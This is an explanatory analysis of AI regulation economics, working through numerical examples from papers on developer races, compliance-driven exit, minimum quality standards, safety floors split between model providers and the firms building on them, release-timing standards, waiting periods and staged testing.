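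Developers can also slow the race by committing to caution. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, and everyone may gain. In the simplified model, if one of two developers with large budgets commits to spending 20 per cent of its budget on speed, the other cuts its own share only slightly, from 26.8 to 25.1 per cent, and both expect higher payoffs. In Gan's model of three developers, however, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each developer keeps without it.

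Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances, and according to the Harris summary, it could also encourage private firms to be more careful. Suppose that, in the simplified model, a public developer with a large budget joins the two private ones and spends only 10 per cent on speed. The overall chance of disaster falls from 26.8 to 25.4 per cent, but the private developers raise their speed share to 28.2 per cent because they face another rival. If each of them also received half of what a private winner gets when the public developer won safely, for instance through free licences, they would cut that share to 25.6 per cent and the chance of disaster would fall to 23.1 per cent. A public project may therefore need to share its results to make its rivals more careful.

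Gan considers the case where each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking some from the others. With two developers, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each puts in 50 per cent, and the chance is 75 per cent. With four or five, developers do as much capability research as they can, and the chance is 81 per cent.

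These results assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own danger, each may race less in a larger field because the prize is a smaller part of the industry's value. In Gan's example, which goes up to five developers, total danger still rises with each one added. Under his main assumption, though, a rule that cut the field from three developers to two would reduce the danger a lot, while cutting it from five to four would not reduce it at all.

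### When compliance costs drive out a developer

Suppose developers compete for a $100 billion prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in the earlier lobbying contest. With n equal developers, each expects a profit equal to the prize divided by n², before the cost of entry. If entry costs $3 billion, five developers enter, because each expects to make $4 billion before that cost. A sixth would reduce that to $2.8 billion, which is less than the cost of entry.

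Now suppose a safety rule raises each developer's fixed costs by $3 billion, to $6 billion. Five developers cannot cover that, but four can, because each of the four expects to make $6.25 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 4 |
| Racing expenditure per developer | 16 | 18.75 |
| Total racing expenditure | 80 | 75 |
| Total entry costs | 15 | 12 |
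| Total compliance costs | 0 | 12 |
| All spending | 95 | 99 |

The exit saves $8 billion in racing and entry costs, but compliance costs $12 billion, so the industry spends $4 billion more overall. The rule has to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile, even before we count the effect on customers. Each remaining developer also spends more on racing because it has a better chance of winning.

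The number of developers can change only by whole numbers, so a compliance cost of up to $1 billion each would drive nobody out and leave racing expenditure at $80 billion. The example also treats racing expenditure as pure waste. Saving $5 billion of it is worth less than $5 billion if some of it pays for research that society wants, and more if it adds danger.

Customers also pay more when a competitor leaves. The earlier pollution example had demand of P = 100 − Q and a private cost of 20 per unit. With the same figures but no pollution, five firms that compete by choosing how much to sell would charge about 33, and four would charge 36. The higher price reduces sales, which lowers society's gain from the market by another 1.2 per cent of its maximum. If that maximum were $1 trillion, the loss would be $12 billion, more than the $8 billion the exit saves. Some customers would also lose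 the model that suited them best.

Lower sales are a benefit if each sale does enough harm to outsiders, as with the polluting monopolist. Vipra and Korinek (2023) make the same point about AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, giving bias, safety problems and unemployment as examples of harm.

### What minimum quality standards do to competition

Hayne Leland argued in 1979 that minimum quality standards, such as licensing, can help when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones. Buyers then offer a price based on average quality, and the best sellers leave the market. A minimum standard raises the average and can bring them back, but a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high in order to limit competition.

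Standards can help even when buyers judge quality perfectly. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studies firms that pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price. They sell products of very different quality because similar products would lead to a price war. When a standard forces the worse product to improve, price competition intensifies, and the better firm raises its own quality to keep its product distinct, although it already met the standard. Ronnen finds that a well-chosen standard raises welfare even without any benefit to outsiders. Napel and Oldehaver (2011), in *A dynamic perspective on minimum quality standards under Cournot competition*, explain that the gain comes from higher quality and a smaller gap between the products.

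The result reverses if firms compete by choosing quantities. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mild standard then always lowers welfare.

In an example that shows the difference, two firms sell to buyers who each want at most one copy of a product. The amount buyers are willing to pay per unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developing a product of quality q costs a firm q²/2, and producing each copy costs nothing.

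| How firms compete | Quality without a standard | Standard | Better firm's response | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On price | 0.253 and 0.048 | 0.060 | Raises quality to 0.255 and cuts its price by 4% | +2.0% |
| On quantity | 0.252 and 0.090 | 0.100 | Hardly changes quality and sells slightly less | −0.6% |

Under quantity competition, the two products are already closer in quality, and a minimum quality standard moves some buyers from the better product to the worse one. Buyers still gain from the improvement, but developing it costs more than it is worth. Higher average quality is therefore not enough to show that a standard helped. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) finds that with three domestic firms, a standard raises average quality but lowers welfare.

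It is unclear whether competition on price or on quantity describes AI better. Developers have cut prices sharply, and a wiki summary of Korinek and Vipra's later research, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, reports pricing that resembles Ronnen's case. But developers must also obtain chips and data centres before they can serve customers, and when capacity is scarce, firms that compete on price can behave as if they had chosen quantities.

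Only part of this theory applies to harm to outsiders. The higher-quality firm in Ronnen's model exceeds the standard because some buyers pay extra for quality. A company may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but it has little reason to pay for one that is harder for other people to use in a cyberattack. Developers that compete for customers would probably do only the minimum for that kind of safety. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model exceeds a common floor because it fears a disaster itself.

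Harm to outsiders also affects whether a standard raises welfare. In the quantity-competition example, the standard would raise welfare if it prevented outside harm worth more than 0.6 per cent of what the market contributes to welfare. In the price-competition example, the standard increases total sales, so it could do more harm than good if each sale is dangerous and the quality improvement does little to prevent that danger.

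### How concentrated the frontier market is

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive but serving another customer costs very little, so the average cost falls as a developer gains customers. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff also keep out new firms. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among less capable models.

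No developer gained a monopoly at the frontier in the years that followed. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counts at least 14 competing companies in October 2024. The summary of his research with Vipra also mentions an entrant that reached the top within 17 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released or announced leading models in September 2026.

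AI developers can be less independent than their number suggests. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 that Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Inflection AI, and that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had invested in Anthropic. An investor with a stake in two rivals loses less when one beats the other, which may weaken the race between them. Shared ownership may also weaken price competition, and a developer that depends on a rival's owner for computing power is easier to shut out.

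The evidence suggests that several developers compete closely at the frontier and that a new one can still reach it, but only with very large resources. The cost of ordinary tests and paperwork is therefore unlikely to drive out a leading developer, though a long delay could if the developer lost its customers while waiting. Developers further behind have smaller budgets, so a fixed compliance cost could drive them out of the market.

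### Exempting small developers

A size threshold can spare small developers the fixed cost of compliance, as in the earlier start-up example. This works well if the exempt developers are too far behind to win the race or cause great harm.

An exemption for close rivals could defeat the rule. In the contest for the $100 billion prize, an exempt developer has to cover only its $3 billion entry cost, so these developers would keep entering until five were competing. Each would then expect to make $4 billion before fixed costs, which is too little for a regulated developer with fixed costs of $6 billion. If there were enough exempt developers, they would replace all the regulated ones, leaving the rule with nobody to apply to, and racing expenditure would return to $80 billion. This is an extreme case, because small developers can rarely compete on equal terms. But the exemption threshold has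 to be low enough that the rule covers any developer that can.

A threshold based on spending also becomes outdated as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model with given abilities halved each year, a model that cost $150 million this year would cost $75 million next year. It would then fall below a $100 million threshold while being just as dangerous. A developer planning to spend $103 million might also cut its budget to $99 million to avoid a $5 million compliance cost.

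Developers could instead share the fixed cost of testing. If one set of test facilities for all five cost $5 billion, each developer would pay $1 billion instead of the $3 billion needed to build its own, and all five could just afford to stay. The industry would spend $100 billion in total, $1 billion more than under the original rule with four developers. In the market with a potential value of $1 trillion, customers and firms would together keep the $12 billion they would otherwise lose through higher prices. This option is worth considering before an exemption because it keeps the rule in force for every developer.

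### Antitrust aims and slower racing

Competition authorities usually try to keep several firms in a market, whereas in the race models having fewer is mostly better. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that economists who expect productivity gains from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. That access depends largely on whether new firms can enter the market and customers can switch at low cost. A merger that left two developers instead of three would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent in Gan's example, but it would also reduce customers' choices.

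Concentration can create dangers that these models leave out. Vipra and Korinek point out that monopoly profits could pay for faster progress, that a few rich companies could weaken regulation, and that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt many industries at once. The later *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) warns that market concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. A merger is also harder to undo than a safety rule, which a legislature can relax if it proves too strict.

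Some measures that help competition would also slow the race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release a product now or test it first. A firm that releases early gains a larger share of the later market, partly because customers find it costly to switch. Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs its firm 100 in liability, and testing before release would show for certain which it is. If the product has a 52 per cent chance of being unsafe, early release loses 4 on average. But if one firm releases early while the other tests, and both products turn out safe, the early firm will have 75 per cent of the later market instead of 50 per cent. The chance that both are safe is 35.5 per cent, so this advantage is worth 8.9 on average, which outweighs the loss of 4. Both firms therefore release early, and neither gains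 an advantage.

If easier switching cut the early firm's later share to 60 per cent, the advantage would be worth only 3.6. A firm would then release early only if it expected its rival to do the same, in which case the two would split the loss. If the share fell below about 56 per cent, both would wait. Similarly, in Gan's model, making the contest half as sensitive to a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly more than removing one of the three developers does. Rules that let customers move their data and settings to another model could therefore weaken the race without reducing the number of developers, but neither paper measures how well they would work in practice.

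Choi and colleagues also describe a case in which competition delays releases too long. If the two products are very similar and tests reveal little, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release, even when both would be better off releasing immediately. A rule that delayed releases further would make this worse. Their model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, so this result gives little reason to hurry the release of an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

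Developers may also want to agree on safety standards without merging. Gan notes that American antitrust law weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. The companies that signed the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings may still raise antitrust concerns. Vipra and Korinek suggest that competition authorities state in advance which safety agreements they will allow, since similar agreements to reduce environmental damage have sometimes conflicted with competition law.

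## Rules for model providers and for the firms that build on them

Many AI products involve at least two companies. A provider builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tune OpenAI's models (train them further) on their own legal data and sell the resulting assistants to lawyers.

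Model providers and the firms that build on them can both make the final product safer, so a safety floor could bind either or both. One reason to bind the firm that builds on the model is that a model's dangers often depend on its use. A chatbot that screens patients, for example, needs safeguards that a grammar checker does not. But a rule for one firm also changes how much safety work the other does.

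### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a provider and a specialist:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The provider builds a model with safety level g.
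4. The specialist raises the safety level to s. It can add safety but cannot remove any.
5. The firms share the revenue, which is proportional to s.

Either firm can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that customers pay for, and the payoffs are

- provider: δrs − c₀g²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ measure how costly safety work is. Because costs rise with the square of a firm's contribution, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

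For example, suppose the firms always share revenue equally, r is 2, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each firm then receives 1 for every unit of final safety. Without a rule, each contributes 0.5, because any more would cost the firm more than it brings in. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm's payoff is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose that a law requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.9, which it already exceeds. If the provider contributes nothing, the specialist now has to reach 0.9 alone, whereas without the law it would stop at 0.5. The provider therefore contributes nothing, because it gets 0.9 without spending anything, which is better than 0.75. The specialist spends 0.81 and keeps only 0.09, but this is still better than withdrawing. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

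Every floor above 0.75 and below 1.0 backfires in this way, because the provider earns more by leaving all the work to the specialist. Floors of 0.75 or less change nothing. The table compares several rules.

| Floor on provider | Floor on finished product | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
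| None | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1.0 | None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| None | 2.0 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The floor of 0.9 on the finished product also wastes money. The two firms together spent 0.5 on safety before the law, and the specialist alone spends 0.81 after it, so society pays more for a less safe product. Adding a floor of 0.5 on the provider restores the original outcome. Any provider floor above about 0.39 would be enough, because cutting back to the minimum would then save the provider too little to be worthwhile.

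Stricter floors on the finished product raise safety. With a floor of 1.2, the provider contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. The specialist earns nothing, so even a small fixed compliance cost would make it withdraw unless the provider did more of the work. The firms' combined payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.19, so the rule raises welfare only if each extra unit of safety is worth more than about 1.55 to outsiders.

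Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the specialist alone backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger. With the same costs and revenue, the range starts at 0.90 if the provider gets 20 per cent of the revenue, and at about 0.61 if the provider gets 80 per cent.

The paper also lets the firms bargain over their shares once they know the rule. In its worked example, the floor is 2 per cent below the unregulated safety level, and the firms choose the shares that maximise their combined payoff. The provider's share rises from 50 to about 88 per cent, each firm does half of the safety work, and the specialist again earns nothing. Bargaining limits the fall in combined payoff to about 1 per cent, compared with a third if the shares had stayed equal, but safety still falls to the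 floor.

### When a rule covers only some uses

A provider usually serves many specialists, and a law may cover only some of them. Suppose half of the provider's business comes from medical firms that must meet a safety floor of 0.9, and half from firms with no floor. The provider's safety work improves every product, and without a rule it would still contribute 0.5. By the same equations, the provider cuts its contribution to 0.25 under the law. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 in the medical products and to 0.75 in the others.

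If only 30 per cent of the provider's business were regulated, it would keep contributing 0.5, because cutting back would lose too much revenue from its other products. It would start cutting back at 40 per cent. In this model, a rule that may be safe for a small sector therefore reduces safety, even in products outside the law, when applied to a provider's main market. In Laufer and colleagues' own example with three specialists, a weak floor on the specialists lowers total safety and safety in two of the three products.

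The same problem can arise when firms invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of this game with different floors and revenue shares, and again found that weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist could backfire. When they varied how much safety work adds to the cost of performance, a floor on the specialist alone led the provider to invest only in performance and leave safety to the specialist.

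### Why both firms may want a rule

The rule in the last row of the table benefits everyone in the model. Each firm contributes 1.0 instead of 0.5, final safety doubles, and both payoffs rise from 0.75 to 1.0. Without a rule, each firm contributes too little because it pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue.

The specialist could not credibly promise to do more. If the provider contributed 1.0, the specialist could add only 0.5 and get 1.25, more than the 1.0 it would get by keeping its promise. The provider would then get 0.5, less than if it had not tried to cooperate. A floor on both firms prevents this. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of revenue in the simple game, floors slightly above both firms' current levels make both better off. They suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

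A provider gains even more from a strict rule that binds only its customers. A floor of 2.0 on the finished product alone gives the provider 1.66 and the specialist nothing, although safety is the same as with floors on both. A provider that campaigns to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models may therefore be seeking a larger share of the profits, even if some uses do need their own rules.

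The case for safety floors on both firms is weaker if the firms can already enforce a contract about safety. A specialist could agree to pay more for a safer model, and a provider could cut off a specialist that skipped promised tests. The floors would then add little to the firms' joint profit, although they could still protect outsiders whose losses neither firm takes into account.

### A model in which floors do not backfire

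*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result in a setting where one provider serves several specialists that compete for customers. The provider first chooses its safety investment, then bargains with each specialist over the fee for using its model. The specialists then add their own safety work and decide how much to sell.

Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, cost the specialist money and reputation. In Tsoy's model, the specialist's cost for each unit it sells is

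a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of safety data the specialist collects and n is the amount the provider supplies. The number ρ is below 1 because general data is less useful for a specialist's particular task. The constant a is the cost that no amount of training can remove, b measures the cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them.

Competition leads the specialists to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A specialist with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which adds little to the industry's total profit. If five specialists sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products) and β is 1, then by Tsoy's formulas the combined safety work behind each product is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise industry profit. It is 9 per cent above the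 level that would maximise profits plus customers' gains. With two specialists that sell less similar products (0.5 on the same scale), it is 15 per cent above the level that would maximise industry profit but 13 per cent below the level that would maximise profits plus customers' gains.

Neither benchmark includes direct harm to people from accidents. Tsoy adds this harm in an extension and finds that it usually justifies more safety investment when training can prevent most of the harm. But safer models also lower costs and increase sales, so if training cannot prevent much of the harm, extra safety investment can increase it.

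Adding competitors can reduce safety. In the same example, going from two specialists to five cuts each one's target for safety work by about 20 per cent, because each sells less and gains less from lower costs. Qian and colleagues find a similar problem in a model of a provider and two specialists, where stronger price competition can weaken the incentive to fine-tune. They study product quality and consumers' gains rather than safety floors, but quality affects safety when a poor product gives bad legal or medical advice.

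In Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it pays for that work before bargaining with the specialists, who then keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider gets half of the gain through a fixed fee, ρ is 0.5, and the specialists still do some of the safety work. The provider then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by use instead, and there are five specialists as before, it collects about an eighth of that best amount.

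Floors work differently here because specialists make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. If each specialist wants a total of 100 units of safety work and the provider supplies the equivalent of 30, the specialist adds 70. A law requiring a total of 90 would then change nothing. If the law required 120, the specialist would add 90 and the provider would still supply 30.

A floor on the provider may have no effect on final safety. If it forces the provider to supply 60, each specialist adds only 40, and the total stays at 100. Tsoy finds that such a rule can still raise the industry's profit, because the provider's work saves every specialist the expense of repeating it. But the floor makes the final products safer only if it exceeds 100. In Laufer and colleagues' simple game, by contrast, a binding floor raises final safety one for one, because the specialist always adds 0.5.

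### The source of the disagreement

According to Tsoy, regulation does not backfire here because the two models treat safety costs, competition and bargaining differently. The earlier numerical example suggests that how the provider is paid is enough to explain this result.

In a variant of that example with the same costs and revenue, the specialist collects all the revenue and pays the provider a fixed fee equal to half of its profit. The firms agree on the fee after the provider has finished its work. Without a rule, the provider again contributes 0.5. The specialist now adds 1.0 because it keeps all the revenue from further improvements, so final safety is 1.5.

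A floor of 1.4 on the finished product, just below this level, does not backfire. If the provider contributed nothing, the specialist would have to spend more on safety, which would reduce its profit and lower the provider's fee from 1.0 to 0.42. The provider would save only 0.25 in costs, so it keeps contributing 0.5. A floor of 1.8 raises its contribution to 0.6. This version has only one specialist and the same rising costs as before, so preventing the backfire requires neither competition nor a different cost curve.

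The main question is therefore whether a provider earns more when it saves its customers safety work. It does if customers can judge a model before they agree on a price, but it may not if they signed a long contract with fixed revenue shares or learn about the model's faults only after building a product on it. Qian and colleagues also note that providers charge for fine-tuning according to how much data the specialist uses. This pricing could give a provider a reason to leave work to its customers, and neither of the other two economic models includes it.

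The payment arrangement also determines whether it matters which firm is legally responsible for an accident. In an extension of Tsoy's model, the firms bargain over both the fee and the specialist's safety work. If a government moves part of the existing liability from specialists to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety investment and profits stay the same. Adding new liability usually raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. If training cannot, the added liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

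Neither paper tests its theoretical model against how providers responded to an actual law. Tsoy assumes that AI gives specialists too small a cost advantage for any of them to drive its rivals out of business. In his model, competition between providers would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that decline predictably with more training data. This exclusion matters a great deal when choosing whom to regulate. If someone steals a model and uses it for a cyberattack, no specialist is involved, so specialists cannot make up for the provider's poor security.

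Laufer and colleagues' simple game also fits such dangers poorly, because it assumes that customers pay for all safety. If customers paid nothing to prevent harm to outsiders, the provider in the game would contribute nothing to preventing it, even without a law. A floor on specialists could not make the provider contribute less, but it would leave all the prevention to the specialists, who may be unable to do it.

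### Choosing whom to bind

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer on possible rules for everyone from chip makers to end users, advises policymakers to identify the harm as precisely as possible and then find whoever is best placed to prevent it. The provider is usually best placed to prevent theft of a model, or harm from dangerous knowledge the model learned in its original training. If the harm is a medical chatbot missing symptoms, the specialist firm that built it may be better placed, because it knows the patients and has the relevant data.

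When either the provider or a specialist could do the work, a regulator should compare their costs. In Tsoy's model, when ρ is 0.5, each specialist benefits as much from 100 training examples of its own as from 10,000 general examples from the provider. If all examples cost the same, the provider can supply them more cheaply only if more than 100 specialists use the model. The comparison is much easier for a security flaw that the provider can fix once for everyone.

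Before setting a safety floor for specialists alone, the regulator should measure how safe their products already are and how much of that safety comes from the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a floor backfires when it is slightly below current practice, where a legislature may be tempted to set it because few firms would object. The danger is greatest if contracts do not reward the provider for a safer model and if the rule covers most of the provider's customers.

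The regulator could reduce this danger by adding a safety floor for the provider, set near the level it already supplies. In Tsoy's model, such a floor would have little effect, good or bad. The regulator would need to test the provider's model separately from the finished products, because a product can pass even when the provider is leaving more of the safety work to its customers. Publishing the results would also help specialists judge the models they buy, making it easier for a provider to charge more for a safer one.

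## Standards, release delays, taxes and audits compared

After deciding which firms to regulate, a regulator must choose what to require of them. It can set a minimum standard, make developers wait before releasing a model, tax the harm they are likely to cause, or have outsiders check their work. Each option slows developers down or costs them money, but they affect a race differently.

### A race over release dates

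Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares several of these measures in one model. The paper is a preliminary preprint without peer review. Two developers start work at the same time and choose only when to release. A model's quality q rises with development time t, quickly at first and then more slowly:

q = 1 − e^(−γt)

where γ is the rate of improvement. A model is worth q to its users and does λ(1 − q)² of harm to outsiders, so a better model is also a safer one. The first developer to release gets a share α of the market, and the other gets the rest. If r is the discount rate, then

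developer's payoff = e^(−rt) × q × market share.

With γ = 1, r = 0.1, α = 0.6, λ = 1 and time measured in years, a developer without a rival waits as long as quality is growing by more than 10 per cent a year. It releases after 2.40 years, when quality is 0.91. The best date for society is slightly later, at 2.64 years, because it also depends on the harm.

A developer that loses the race to market no longer has reason to hurry, so it releases at 2.40 years and gets 40 per cent of the market, a payoff of 0.286 in present value. A developer that releases first gets more than this if it releases at 0.72 years or later. Each knows that the other will release as soon as leading is better than following, so both release at 0.72 years, when quality is only 0.51. Welfare (the value to users minus the harm) is then 0.03, compared with 0.71 at the best release date.

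Almost all of this loss comes from preemption. If both developers waited until 2.40 years and still ignored the harm, welfare would be only 0.003 below its maximum. The gap is this small because the model assumes that the quality users pay for also protects outsiders. If users cared little about the dangers to other people, a developer without a rival would do much more damage.

### Standards and taxes

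In this model, a regulator can correct the release timing by banning the release of any AI model with quality below 0.93. Neither developer can then release before 2.64 years. By that time, waiting longer would reduce even a sole developer's profit, so both release then. Each developer's profit is about 50% higher than in the race. Qi also finds that developers release earlier when there are more of them, but with a standard the release date stays the same regardless of their number.

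An imperfect standard can still raise welfare. A minimum quality of 0.7 would delay release to 1.20 years and raise welfare to 0.46. A standard can also be too strict, but the race in this example destroys so much value that a standard would do more harm than good only if it held models back for more than about 34 years. If the first developer got only 52 per cent of the market, the race would be much milder, with releases at 1.44 years, and a standard would be worse than no rule if it delayed release beyond about 5.7 years.

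A tax equal to the harm works less well. By Qi's formulas, it delays release from 0.72 to 1.05 years and closes about half of the welfare gap. Qi's own figures, which assume a first-mover share of 70 per cent, are a delay from 0.38 to 0.78 years and 54 per cent of the gap. The tax makes an early release less profitable, but whoever releases first still gets 60 per cent of the remaining profit, so each developer still wants to release just before the other. To delay release to the best date, the tax would have to be about 72 times the harm. For the same reason, liability in the earlier deployment model had to exceed the harm to others.

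The standard does well partly because Qi assumes that a regulator can measure quality exactly. Qi notes that the bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act have repeatedly missed their deadlines, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a delay. Qi also represents quality as a single number, but real AI systems can become more useful and more dangerous at the same time, so another year of development might increase the harm. A regulator would have to set the standard for safety itself, which is harder to test than usefulness.

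### Waiting periods

Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes released models worse. Under such a rule, a developer might have to announce that its model is finished and then wait 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks, before releasing it. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, because the regulator reviews a fixed version. According to Qi, rivals would then announce at 0.42 years so that they could still release at 0.72, and the released models would have a quality of 0.34 instead of 0.51.

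The payoffs in Qi's appendix do not support this result, even if development does stop. A developer that announces first at time a gets

0.6 × e^(−0.1(a + 0.3)) × q(a).

The waiting period multiplies both this payoff and the follower's by e^(−0.03), because the income arrives 0.3 years later. Leading therefore still becomes better than following at 0.72 years. Both developers announce then and release at 1.02 years, with quality unchanged at 0.51. The rule lowers welfare by 3 per cent because it postpones the benefits and the harms without improving the models.

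If developers can keep improving their models during the wait, the rule has no effect, because they announce at 0.42 years, keep working, and release at 0.72 years as before. Qi expects quality to rise in this case, but it would rise only if developers announced no earlier than 0.72 years. A regulator could achieve this by starting the waiting period only when a model reached a fixed stage of development.

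| Waiting period of 0.3 years | Announcement | Release | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Qi's stated result | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 | −0.49 |
| Development stops, by Qi's payoffs | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Development continues, developers choose when to announce | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Development continues, no announcement before 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

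A waiting period can therefore help, but only if developers use it to improve their models and cannot start it early. Whether development would stop in practice depends on how the regulator runs the review. Qi cites American drug approval and the filing system that China has required for generative AI services since August 2023 as reviews that freeze the product, but offers no data on whether the Chinese system has made models worse.

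Qi points out that a freeze can also do harm when progress is uncertain, because a developer that has to commit to one version cannot respond to what it learns afterwards. A regulator could avoid this by allowing repairs during the review and retesting the changed model. Qi also accepts that a review may do more good than harm if it separates good AI models from bad ones, a benefit the main model leaves out.

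### Disagreement about the danger

Developers and regulators may disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what a regulator should do when it cannot observe what a developer believes. In the paper's May 2026 version, a single developer can release a product to everyone immediately or test it on a limited group first and then decide whether to release it widely. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is.

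Suppose a product is worth 10 to each user, and is either harmless or does 100 of harm to other people per user. The regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, so the expected harm of 20 per user exceeds the benefit. The developer thinks the chance is only 5 per cent. If it has to pay for any harm after the fact, it expects to pay 5 per user and releases the product to everyone. Liability would have prevented the release if the developer had shared the regulator's estimate.

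The regulator could instead charge a tax of 20 per user in advance, based on its own estimate, and drop the tax if a test showed the product to be harmless. The developer would no longer release an untested product to everyone, but it might still test on too many people, because an optimistic developer expects the test to show that the product is harmless and is willing to pay more for it.

Suppose that a test on a share m of the population has a √m chance of settling the question, and that the test period and the later period count equally. In the model, the regulator would then prefer to test on 16 per cent of the population, but the developer would choose 23 per cent. Raising the tax to about 22 would bring the developer's choice down to 16 per cent, but a developer that shared the regulator's view would then test on only 11 per cent. The regulator can't rely on asking developers what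 they believe, because each would claim to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the test and then decide whether to allow a full release. In the example, the regulator allows a test on 16 per cent of the population. Both kinds of developer test on the full 16 per cent, since they earn money from every test user and pay no tax. If the test shows that the product is harmless, the regulator approves it. Otherwise, the developer has to withdraw it.

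The regulator estimates that this plan is worth 1.6 per person over the two periods, while an immediate release to everyone would lose 2. Most of the gain comes from preventing the immediate release, which the tax also does. Under either tax, welfare is within 4 per cent of the best result. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could match the limit exactly if it rose sharply once a developer exceeded the permitted number of users. Their result is therefore a strong argument against liability but a weaker one against taxes in general. Staged testing also works when a developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

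These calculations assume that the regulator's estimate is correct. If the developer's estimate of 5 per cent is correct instead, immediate release is worth 14.5 per person and the staged plan only 4.6, partly because the regulator withdraws the product whenever the test is inconclusive. The staged plan gains 3.6 if the regulator is right and loses 9.9 if the developer is right. Assuming one of the two estimates is correct, the regulator should choose the staged plan only if its own estimate is at least 73 per cent likely to be correct.

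Staged testing is less useful when nobody can reverse a release, as with open-weight models. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should then either permit or forbid the release, depending on the expected benefit and harm.

The model does not include a race between developers, but a race adds a reason to make staged testing compulsory. Qi finds that developers shorten a limited release when being first is worth more. Some developers still choose a limited release, and Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks.

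### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

Standards and staged tests both need someone who can judge a model. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Governments would set the results they want, such as a low accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

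In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government should pay these private regulators. They add regulators to the earlier model, in which developers either take precautions or skip them. A careful regulator catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, but spends 1 unit more on tools and staff than a careless regulator, which never catches one. Developers can see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to take precautions.

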